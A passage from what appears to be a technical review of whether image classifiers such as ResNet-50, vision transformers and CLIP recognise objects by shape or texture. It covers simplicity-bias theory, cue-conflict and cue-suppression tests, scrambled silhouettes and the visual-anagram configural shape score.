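In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave evidence about the label. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle even though the square predicted the label better. A mug's handle covers far fewer pixels than its glazed wall, so the result suggests that a network could rely more on the wall even if the handle predicted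 the label better.

Their theory compares two features with availabilities a₁ and a₂. It predicts that a wide two-layer ReLU network will rely more on the first whenever a₁μ₁ is greater than a₂μ₂, where μ rises with a feature's predictivity. Suppose texture is three times as available as the handle but predicts the label correctly only 70% of the time, which corresponds to a μ of 0.52. The network would then rely more on the handle than on texture only if the handle's μ exceeded 1.57, which means predicting the label correctly more than 94% of the time.

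A second theorem is that linear networks have no such bias, which seems to contradict the two-cue model. The results differ partly because Hermann and colleagues used cues too noisy for any rule to classify every example correctly. A logistic model then has a single best set of weights, which compensates exactly for the scale of each cue, and it reaches them if training continues long enough. When both cues are perfect, no best set exists, and the model keeps the ratio of weights it began with. The theorem for ReLU networks also depends on several approximations, including very small noise, and the predicted difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so the image experiments are the stronger evidence.

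The group also trained ResNet-18 to recognise birds in pictures where the background often matched the type of bird. The network relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the type of bird. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved recognition of birds on mismatched backgrounds.

Availability is still hard to define and measure. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing definitions of an easy feature: one that varies slowly across the input, one that a linear probe can read before training, or one with a short description. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label, so availability and correlation may not be fully separable. The measure also missed a second shortcut that the network learned later. Unless availability is measured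 before training, the concept risks being circular, because "available" could just mean "whatever the network ended up using".

Texture is not always the easy cue to learn. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined tasks in which many fine patterns predict the label best, and found that networks often used a few coarse patterns of light and dark instead. A mug's silhouette is also coarse, so it might be easier to learn than the mug's speckles.

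The amount of training data may change which cue a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest message that transmits all the labels. The message describes a rule and corrects its errors. Suppose, with invented values, that a texture rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a handle rule takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. Corrections take on average 0.47 bits per image for the texture rule and 0.08 for the handle rule, so the handle rule gives the shorter message once there are more than about 2,300 images. In a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor would. But if the texture rule labels every training image correctly, the handle rule never gives the shorter message, however many images there are.

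### Several features that are each enough

A mug has more than one shape feature that identifies it, so a network might learn the rim and never need the handle. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) analyses this situation using the example of cars, which a network can recognise by their headlights, wheels or windows.

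In the theory's simplest example, each category has two features. For mugs, 80% of photographs would show both handle and rim, 10% mainly the handle and 10% mainly the rim. A network that starts with a slightly stronger response to rims develops that response first. It soon classifies 90% of the images correctly, and those images then contribute almost nothing to further training. The remaining 10%, which lack a clear rim, are too few for it to learn the handle, so it memorises them. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but accuracy on new images stays at 90%. With another random start, the network might have learned the handle instead.

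In this theory, averaging the outputs of several such networks solves the problem, because at least one of them will have learned any given feature. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, ten copies of a ResNet-34 network averaged 71.7% accuracy individually and reached 76.9% when combined. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a single new network to reproduce the combined scores instead of the labels, a method called distillation, and it reached 73.7%. The combined scores carry more information than the labels. If a vase has a slightly handle-like bulge, for example, the networks that have learned handles give "mug" a small score, and the new network must learn something about handles to match it.

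To check that images contain several features that are each sufficient for classification, the two researchers discarded parts of a network's internal activity and trained new networks on the rest. In one case they kept only an eighth of the channels, the separate streams of information in a layer. The accuracy of single networks fell from 79.1% to 76.9%, but the accuracy of the combined networks fell only from 82.6% to 82.2%. This shows that the features are redundant, although they need not be parts that people would name.

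Shah and colleagues found that combining networks did not help on their data, because every network relied on the same simplest feature. The two accounts therefore imply different outcomes for the handle. If the handle is about as easy to learn as the rim, only some networks with the same design and training data should learn it. If it is harder to learn than glaze, nearly all of them will fail to learn it, and averaging their outputs will not help.

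### From small models to photographs

Most of the proofs cover networks with one or two layers, two categories, and features that are separate by construction. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, for example, the features are orthogonal, so a filter can respond to one without responding to the others. A mug's handle and its outline are not separate in this way. With many categories, as in ImageNet, a single easy cue is also less likely to bring the loss close to zero, because a glaze that separates mugs from bowls may not separate them from teapots.

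The theorems of *Gradient Starvation* and of Hermann and colleagues also treat a very wide network as nearly linear in its weights. Such a model only adjusts how much it uses each of a fixed set of features, while ordinary networks can build new ones. Allen-Zhu and Li give evidence that this difference matters. Training ten nearly linear models as one large sum worked better than training them separately and averaging. Real networks did better when trained separately and averaged. Ten ResNet-34s trained as a sum reached 68.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, lower than a single ResNet-34. The nearly linear models also gained little or nothing from distillation. The theorems are therefore better evidence that the mechanism could operate than of how strongly it affects a deep network.

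### Learning the image instead of the label

A different training objective could keep driving a model to learn about handles after it can label mugs correctly. A model trained to reproduce an image, or to predict missing pieces of it, also has to get the handle's position and curve right. The label and the look of the glaze don't determine these, so the model keeps making errors there until it learns more about handles.

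Pan, Zhou and Yan (2022) proved a version of this claim in *Towards Understanding Why Mask-Reconstruction Pretraining Helps in Downstream Tasks*. They kept the assumption that each category has several features, any of which is enough to identify it, and analysed a small convolutional network trained to fill in hidden patches. This network learns all the features of each category and keeps them when it later trains on labels, whereas a network trained only on labels learns just some of them. The proof doesn't cover how parts are arranged, because the network adds up each filter's responses over all patches. A loop at the side of a cylinder therefore counts the same as a loop over the top.

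Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used generative image models as classifiers. Their classifiers estimate how probable an image is given each label and pick the label that makes it most probable, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given the image. For photographs they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The model denoises a noisy copy of the photograph once for each label, and the classifier picks the label that gives the smallest error.

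On bird pictures with mismatched backgrounds, the generative classifier's accuracy for the worst-performing group was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. On tissue images from a hospital absent from training, it was 90.8% against 78.3%. The generative image models were much larger, but enlarging the ordinary classifier did not improve its results on the birds. Li and colleagues also measured how strongly individual examples influenced training on a text task. The influence of examples that fit the shortcut soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but stayed roughly constant in the generative one.

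Simply adding an objective of this kind may not be enough. On the text task, a classifier trained to predict the words as well as the label was 35.4% accurate on the worst group, against 35.7% without the extra objective. When the model instead had to predict the words given the label, and classified by comparing labels, worst-group accuracy rose to 61.4%, though average accuracy fell from about 91% to 80%. These results fit poorly with the theory of Pan and colleagues, but that theory concerns images, and its network fills in patches before it sees any labels.

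A model that learns more features may still not rely on them. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, describes each category by its average cue values and their spread. If the cues vary independently, it weights each cue by the difference between the two categories' averages, divided by the variance. In the two-cue example with 10% exceptions, texture gets a weight of 4.8/3.24 = 1.48 and contributes 3 × 1.48 = 4.4 to the score. If the handle's value varies little around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the handle contributes 2/0.0225 = 89 and decides the category when the cues conflict. If its standard deviation is above 0.67, it contributes less than 4.4 and texture decides.

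Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger simulation. With a consistent core feature, the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. With a more variable core feature, the generative method did worse on both familiar and shifted data. Handles vary from thin loops to thick square ones, so how much an image model relies on them should depend on whether it represents them all as one feature. Handles are also small, which makes them harder to learn here too, because an error in a few pixels adds little to the total error. Some large image-generating models have a stronger preference for shape, but they also trained on far more data, which could account for part of the difference.

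## Recognition tests that set shape against texture

In an ordinary photograph of a mug, the shape and the glaze both indicate a mug, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them a network used. To find out, researchers either show the network images whose shape and texture indicate different categories and see which cue it follows, or weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy falls. The two methods have led to different conclusions about the same networks.

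### Making a cue-conflict image

A cue-conflict image has the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of them by style transfer. For the cat photograph, the style transfer program records how the filters of a trained network respond at each position. For a close-up of elephant skin, it records how strongly pairs of filters respond together, averaged over the whole picture. These averages describe which patterns the skin contains but not where they are. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its filter responses roughly match the cat photograph's and its averages roughly match the skin's.

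The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle, chair and truck. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. Animals have skin or fur, but a bottle has no very distinctive surface, so the "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. There were five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 images the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 in which shape and texture conflicted.

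Networks did much worse than people on both silhouettes and edge drawings, which are a simpler way to test for shape than style transfer. But these pictures look very different from the photographs the networks trained on, and that alone might explain the errors. Style transfer keeps the images closer to photographs.

### The shape-bias ratio

Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a network sees 100 conflict images and names the shape in 12 and the texture in 48, its shape bias is 12/60, or 20%. The other 40 answers match neither cue and are not counted.

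Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that very different networks can therefore get the same score, as the first two rows below show. The last two rows are measurements from *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), which compared two networks of the same design, ResNet-50. One learned its features from ImageNet labels, and the other from working out how far a photograph had been rotated.

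| Network | Names the shape | Names the texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented network A | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Invented network B | 8% | 2% | 90% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, features from labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| ResNet-50, features from rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |

The rotation network has a clearly higher shape bias, mainly because it names fewer textures. It is hardly any better at naming shapes.

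The ratio also depends on which answers the scoring allows. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 categories, while the test allows only a short list. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21% when all 1,000 categories were allowed. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. On these averages, using the short list raises shape bias from 16% to 40% without any change to the networks.

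### The original results

In the main test by Geirhos and colleagues, ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and said there was no right answer. People's shape bias was 95.9%. Among four networks trained on ImageNet, it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

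Another ten people were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture's category, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. A network trained on a different large collection of photographs preferred texture, much like its counterpart trained on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that such networks tend to classify by local texture rather than global shape, though training on restyled images could reverse the preference. "Texture bias" became a standard description of convolutional networks, largely because of this test.

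The networks did contain information about the shapes. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the late activity of a ResNet-50 as it processed conflict images. The probes identified the shape's category 66% of the time and the texture's 81% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, probes identified shape more often than texture, at 78% against 66%. In both networks, the shape information became harder to recover in the steps just before the output.

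### Faults in the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues, who dispute the texture-bias account, find three faults in the design:

1. The texture also carries colour and pieces of shape. In one image, a boat has a chair texture in which parts of chairs are still visible.
2. The texture covers the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks pool evidence from the whole picture, so a cue that fills the picture has an advantage over one confined to the object.
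3. People answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have steered them towards shape.

A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues fits the second objection. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with the style-transfer images. The two sets of images also differ in other ways, so the background may not be the whole reason.

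People also have trouble recognising some of the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both categories in each conflict image, and these people got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Someone who answers "cat" for a cat with elephant skin may therefore prefer shape, or may not recognise the texture.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues make the more basic objection that a conflict test measures which cue a network prefers, when what matters is how much it relies on each. Feature reliance is how much accuracy falls when one kind of cue is suppressed, and a network can prefer one cue while relying on another.

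Suppose a network gives every mug photograph 2 points for shape and, in 30 out of 100 photographs, another 3 points for a distinctive glaze. It answers "mug" whenever the total is positive. Covering the mugs with an equally distinctive texture from another category gives each a score of 2 − 3 = −1, and the network follows the texture every time, so its shape bias is zero. Yet the network still recognises all 100 mugs after smoothing removes the glazes from the original photographs, and it recognises only 30 if the shapes are destroyed instead.

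The real conflict test could have exaggerated the role of texture in this way, because Geirhos and colleagues used only textures that all four networks classified correctly, and ordinary photographs often have less distinctive surfaces.

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
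- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- **Texture:** they averaged each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths fine patterns but keeps strong edges.
- **Colour:** they converted the photograph to greyscale.

A tile in the coarser grid is about 75 pixels wide, so a mug's handle might fit whole inside one. A tile in the finer grid is about 37 pixels wide and would usually contain only part of the handle. The finer shuffle also scrambles the mug's outline, so it removes both global and local shape.

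Twenty people took part. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, again for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 written names or pressed a "not clear" button. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for people and for five of the 12 networks.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
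|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling small tiles of the image lowered accuracy the most, both for people and for every network. The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it recognises objects mainly by texture. Modern training, which runs longer and alters the training images in more varied ways, more than doubled the share of accuracy that the same design kept when small tiles were shuffled.

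CLIP came closest to people on both shape tests and the texture test, while EfficientNet was slightly closer on colour. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions direct learning towards meaning and away from surface detail. CLIP also trained on 400 million images, but a large training set isn't enough by itself, since EfficientNet trained on 300 million and kept only 24% on the local-shape test.

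The edges of shuffled tiles add false lines to the picture, which affects how large the human advantage looks. When the researchers drew the lines of an 8 by 8 grid over unshuffled photographs, the standard ResNet-50 fell to 54%, compared with 7% when they shuffled the tiles. The lines therefore caused much of the drop, but not all of it.

The scoring was also stricter for networks, whose answers counted only if their probability was above one half, while people only had to pick a name. Counting each network's top answer instead raised the standard ResNet-50's score on the local-shape test from 28% to 36%. The score of ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, rose from 65% to 75%, almost level with people.

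The choice of photographs might also have favoured the networks, because the researchers mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. But they found the same pattern across the whole of ImageNet, where shuffling small tiles harmed a ResNet-50's performance more than smoothing did in 88% of the 1,000 categories. Shuffling did unusually little harm in categories such as zebra, corn and stone wall, as one would expect of things with such distinctive patterns.

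### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five collections of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy moderately on images of tissue and blood cells but had little effect on images of skin and the retina.

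On the satellite and aerial images, smoothing reduced accuracy substantially in all five collections, and removing colour also reduced it noticeably. Shuffling had less effect than it did on everyday photographs. Many of the categories, such as fields and residential areas, are repeated patterns, so texture is a good guide to the label. All these networks had the same design, so the differences must come from the images and labels. This agrees with the theory that training strengthens whichever available cues reduce the training loss.

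Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no alteration isolates a single cue, since smoothing leaves some texture and shuffling leaves some shape. Modern training may also have prepared networks for the test, because blanking out patches of training images resembles shuffling tiles. People might also behave differently with longer viewing or more than 16 categories.

### Whether the alterations are equally strong

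A larger drop in accuracy can mean that a network relies more on a cue, or that the alteration removed more of that cue. The image measurements that Burgert and colleagues used to check their method show that shuffling removed much more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture. After shuffling in a 6 by 6 grid, the average of their two shape measures was 18% of its original value. After smoothing, the average of their two texture measures was 52% of its original value.

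Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to measure the alterations on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of simple measurements and calculated the ratio of the distance between the 16 categories to the spread within them. If, for example, this ratio falls from 2.0 for the original images to 1.5 for blurred ones, blurring has removed 1 − 1.5/2.0, or 25%, of the separation. Researchers can then test networks on texture and shape alterations that remove the same amount of separation.

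Jiang and colleagues used ordinary blur to suppress texture and a smooth warping of the picture to suppress shape. At matched levels, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the earlier conclusion.

The matching is probably not the only reason for the reversal, because the alterations also changed. In a pilot test before the matched comparison, with one setting of each alteration, four of the five networks already did worse under blur than under warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. A warped mug still has a bent handle attached to its side, whereas shuffling breaks up both the handle and the side. Blur also weakens fine edges, so some of the damage counted as loss of texture may be loss of local shape.

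The common scale relies on simple measurements, which may miss information that a network uses. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and images they tested. Together, the two studies show that whether a network appears to rely more on shape or texture depends heavily on how the experimenter removes each.

### Shading and other three-dimensional cues

Swapping the texture in a photograph often disturbs the shading that shows an object's depth. To avoid this, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, used 3D computer models of objects. They rendered ten models in each of ten categories, including mugs, from 12 directions on a black background, and covered the surfaces with textures from the same categories. One version kept the shading and the shadows that parts of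 an object cast on one another. The other was a flat silhouette filled with the texture, in which a mug with its handle pointing at the viewer would be little more than a patterned block.

The networks and people did different tasks. Each of five networks gave one answer per image, and the researchers counted whether it matched the shape or the texture. They told the 125 students to name the shape in one set of trials and the texture in the next. A student could therefore name both, but a network that answered with the texture could not also name the shape.

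With flat silhouettes, the networks named the shape in 35% of trials on average and the texture in 27%. Students identified 87% of the shapes and 56% of the textures. Cutler and colleagues note that the difference in tasks can't explain the gap in naming shapes, because the networks would have reached only about 62% even if every texture answer had been a shape answer. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the gap. The students had practice trials and no time limit, whereas the networks had no practice with patterned objects on black backgrounds.

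Students who answered by pressing keys instead of clicking on outline icons were still much better at shape than texture. The icons in the original test are therefore unlikely to explain all of people's preference for shape.

Adding shading raised the networks' shape answers from 35% to 46% and lowered their texture answers from 27% to 19%, so their average shape bias rose from 56% to 70%. The students' shape bias rose less, from 87% to 92%, but it had less room to rise. Even with flat silhouettes, four of the five networks named the shape more often than the texture. The exception was Swin, a vision transformer that at first compares patches only within small windows.

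Shading helped students only with less typical views, where it raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. When objects faced the viewer or stood in profile, students were right 95% of the time with or without it. Networks gained more from shading on these typical views (12 percentage points) than on the others (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern that they have seen before. The evidence is only suggestive, because students were already so accurate on typical views that shading could hardly have helped them there.

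Before further training, a vision transformer correctly named 62% of the shaded shapes. The researchers then trained only its final layer, which combines features the network has already computed, on shaded images. Accuracy rose to 95–98% on shaded images and reached 82–83% on flat silhouettes, which weren't in the training set, so the existing features were enough to tell these shapes apart. But the same 100 computer models of objects appeared in training and testing, so the network may have learned those particular mugs, for example, without getting better at recognising new ones.

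### Texture bias and local shape

A test by Kim and colleagues shows shape and texture separately instead of combining them. They drew white contours on black for ten categories with distinctive shapes, and rearranged small patches from inside the object for ten with distinctive surfaces. A network's score for each cue depends on where it ranks the correct category among all 1,000. First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet have given very different results on these tests.

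| Test images | Preference for shape |
|---|---|
| Style transfer, Geirhos and colleagues | 22% |
| Separate contours and textures, Kim and colleagues | 51% |
| Textured flat silhouettes, Cutler and colleagues | 56% |
| Textured objects with shading, Cutler and colleagues | 69% |

The tests also differ in their categories and scoring, and the even balance in the second row may partly reflect how the researchers chose the categories. Still, the scores range from 22% to 69%, so a shape-bias score can't be treated as a fixed property of a network. The low score in the first row shows that ResNet-50 usually follows the texture in style-transfer images, but the smoothing test suggests that it often doesn't need texture to recognise an ordinary photograph.

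Some of what the original test counted as texture was probably local shape. A network that responds to the neck and shoulders of a bottle will answer "bottle" to a crowd of small bottles, and the test counts that answer as texture. Networks may also have used local contours when their answers counted as shape, because Kim and colleagues found that the categories whose shapes networks recognised in conflict images tended to be those they recognised from edges, but not those they recognised from silhouettes.

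Reliance on local shape would reconcile many of the conflict test's results with the large drop in accuracy when small image tiles are shuffled. It can't explain every texture answer, because some textures, such as elephant skin, don't contain small copies of the object.

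## Recognition tests with outlines, fragments and rearranged parts

A network that relies on shape instead of texture may still use only a small piece of the contour, such as the curve of a handle. To test whether a network uses local or global shape, researchers remove the texture or hold it constant, then change how the object's pieces fit together.

### Scrambled silhouettes

Nicholas Baker and three other psychologists published the best-known early tests in 2018, in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They tested AlexNet and VGG-19, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five out of 1,000 possible labels.

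VGG-19, the better of the two networks, recognised 20 of 40 black silhouettes but only 2 of 40 outline drawings, which people recognised easily. Colour affected its results even when it carried no information about the object. It recognised only 9 of the silhouettes when they were red and 7 when they were white on a black background.

One of the two outlines the network recognised was a coffee mug. Its five guesses included "cup", but its first was "sunglass". Baker's team suggest that it responded to the curve of the handle, which resembles the frame of sunglasses. Similarly, for a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, its guesses included "warplane" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear overall.

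To test this explanation, the researchers rearranged the parts of six silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognise, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, while keeping most of the local contours. Ten students who saw each picture for one second named 28% of the scrambled objects and 97% of the intact ones. With unlimited time, they named only 37% of the scrambled ones. VGG-19's guesses included the correct label for five of the six scrambled objects. For the sixth, a shirt, it guessed "sweatshirt".

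In the reverse test, the researchers gave the same six silhouettes sawtooth edges but kept their overall form intact. People had no difficulty with these, but *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* (2026) reports that the network's accuracy fell below chance.

Together, the two tests are good evidence that VGG-19 depended on local contours, but they used only six objects and one network. Scrambling did affect the network somewhat. On average, it gave the correct label about 2.3 times as much probability when the object was intact, a difference that the five-guess scoring does not show. The sawtooth edges are also an unfamiliar pattern, which might disrupt even a network that represents global shape.

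A network may also contain information about global shape that other cues override. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020) examined this possibility in *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification* by retraining networks on shape tasks. They concluded that the networks picked up fragments of contour but not global shape.

### Flipping half an animal

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) changed the arrangement more subtly, by cutting silhouettes of animals across the middle, flipping the lower half from left to right and rejoining the halves. Doing this to the silhouette of a mug with its handle on the right would leave the top half of the handle there and move the bottom half to the left. The silhouette would keep almost every stretch of its contour but would no longer have the shape of a mug.

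The flip made people less accurate but had little effect on the networks. Changing the networks' training or design to make them more like the brain did not make them sensitive to the flip.

Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip doesn't change a symmetric shape, such as a bowl or a frog seen from above, so even a network that is sensitive to arrangement should give the same answer. They add that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. These weaknesses could make networks look less sensitive than they are, but they can't explain the whole result, because people did worse on the same pictures.

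### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that uses pairs of pictures they call visual anagrams. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged differently in a 4 by 4 grid. One might show a wolf and the other an elephant, so telling the two animals apart depends on how the pieces are arranged.

A diffusion model generates both at once, removing noise a little at a time:

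1. The program starts with random noise and chooses a new order for the 16 squares.
2. The model estimates what noise to remove so that the picture will look more like a wolf.
3. The program puts the squares of the noisy picture in the new order, and the model estimates what noise to remove so that this version will look more like an elephant.
4. The program moves the squares of the elephant estimate back to their original places, adds the two estimates and uses the sum to remove some of the noise.
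5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a clear picture remains.

The combined estimate is ε = ε(wolf) + π⁻¹(ε(elephant)), where π is the reordering and π⁻¹ undoes it. A second round adds detail and produces a picture 256 pixels wide, with squares 64 pixels wide. Every prompt asks for a painting in black on a grey background, so the style does not indicate which animal is shown.

The collection contains 72 pairs showing nine kinds of animal, including bears, frogs and turtles. The configural shape score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly. If the pictures in a pair are x₁ and x₂, their correct names are y₁ and y₂, and f is the network, then

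CSS = (number of pairs with f(x₁) = y₁ and f(x₂) = y₂) / (total number of pairs).

A network that guesses at random among nine animals gets both pictures in a pair right 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9). A network that tallies the pieces without regard to their positions must give the same answer to both pictures, so its CSS would be zero even if it got one right in every pair, or 50% of all the pictures. Responding less to texture can raise a network's shape bias but not its CSS.

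The pictures match closely but not exactly, because the program trims each one to 224 pixels before the test. This removes a strip from the 12 outer squares, and different squares are on the outside in each version.

### Scores from near zero to near human

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks, whose scores covered almost the whole range from chance to human level. The pair counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

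| Network | Training | Pairs with both animals right (of 72) | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with captions | 56 | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled pictures | 17 | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled pictures | 12 | 16.7% |

SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the ordinary ViT-B/16 are vision transformers of nearly the same design, with almost equal ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), but SigLIP gets more than three times as many pairs right. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of whether a network can use the arrangement of an object's pieces.

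People took the same test. They saw each picture for three quarters of a second, then half a second of grey noise, and chose one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues plot the human score as a dashed line without giving its value, and say that the best networks approach it.

The reason SigLIP did better is less clear. It learned from captions, but it also trained on far more pictures, and Doshi and colleagues obtained its answers differently. They compared SigLIP's internal representation of each picture with written descriptions of the nine animals. For the ordinary ViT-B/16, they scored each animal by the highest score among its ImageNet labels, such as several breeds of cat.

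A network may have a low CSS because it can't recognise painted animals, even if it doesn't ignore arrangement. ImageNet consists mainly of photographs, while huge collections of captioned pictures include many paintings. The scores alone don't show how much this difference affected them.

### Why a higher shape bias barely helps

Three training methods that raise shape bias had little or no effect on CSS. The first replaces the textures in training photographs with unrelated ones. The second trains the network on pictures altered slightly to cause errors, and the third lets only the strongest responses in each layer pass to the next.

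A network can adapt to all three without learning how parts fit together. For example, if fur no longer predicts "wolf", the curve of an ear may still predict it. Doshi and colleagues examined which parts of a picture influenced a ResNet-50 trained on altered textures. These were often small patches rather than the whole object.

They also showed that shape bias can rise without any training. Removing the misleading texture from the background of cue-conflict images, while leaving it on the object, raised shape bias about as much as training on altered textures did. Across the 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and CSS was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

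### Could a network cheat at the joins?

Rearranging the squares could bring the two halves of an eye together where squares meet, and a network might recognise the animal from that detail alone. To check, Doshi and colleagues tested three BagNets, convolutional networks whose units each respond to only a small window of the picture, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the network. Each network adds up the evidence from all its windows.

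The BagNets scored 41%, 55% and 61% on ImageNet, but got both animals right in only two, one and four of the 72 pairs. Details that fit inside a 33-pixel window are therefore enough to classify many ordinary photographs but not to pass the test.

A network might still pass by using local shape. It could recognise one newly formed part, such as an ear or a trunk that runs across two squares, without relating it to the rest of the body. Each square is 64 pixels wide, so such a part could be too big for a BagNet and still be much smaller than the animal. For a mug, this would be like recognising a handle whose two halves came from different squares, without detecting that it was attached to a cylinder.

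Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the arrangement of whole objects and did not directly test how networks combine parts. All nine categories are animals, so the scores are only indirect evidence about mugs.

### How high-scoring networks combine the pieces

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so researchers can limit the distance over which information travels between them. DINOv2-B/14 divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer at a time. In one version of the test, each patch could draw information only from patches within one or two steps, counting horizontal and vertical moves, and in the other only from patches farther away. The network's summary of the whole picture, which it uses for classification, could still draw on every patch.

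Limiting the middle layers to nearby patches changed the summary considerably and sharply reduced CSS. The same limit had less effect in the early and late layers. Removing the nearby patches instead made little or no difference in any layer. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the network relies on information from distant patches and combines it mainly in the middle layers. The ordinary ViT-B/16, which had a much lower CSS, depended less on distant patches.

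However, the two restrictions remove very different numbers of patches. At most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of any patch, counting the patch itself, so restricting attention to nearby patches removes about 95% of them, while excluding nearby patches removes only about 5%. Removing the same number of patches at random would help to show how much of the effect is due to distance. Two steps are also only 28 pixels, less than half the width of a puzzle square, so some of the "distant" patches belong to the same square.

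Attention limits can't be applied to most convolutional networks, so the researchers also compared how different networks represented three kinds of picture pair:

- a wolf and an elephant built from the same squares
- a wolf and an elephant built from different squares
- two wolves built from different squares

They used 60 pairs of each kind. For every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the patterns of activity for the two images in a pair, which is 1 when the patterns point in the same direction and lower when they don't. The wolf and elephant with shared squares should be the most similar if the squares determine a network's response, and the two wolves should be if the animal determines it.

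In EVA-CLIP's early layers, the similarity of two pictures depended mostly on whether they shared squares. Just past the middle of the network, the representations of the two wolves started to become more alike, and by the last layers, sharing squares no longer made a difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same squares were the most similar even in the final layers, and showing the same animal added only a little similarity.

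Across the 86 networks, CSS had a correlation of 0.80 with how much showing the same animal increased similarity in the last layer, and of −0.70 with how much sharing squares increased it. The pattern also held among the DINOv2 networks, which learned their features without category labels. The attention tests are better evidence of how the processing happens, because they intervene on the network, while the correlations describe the end result.

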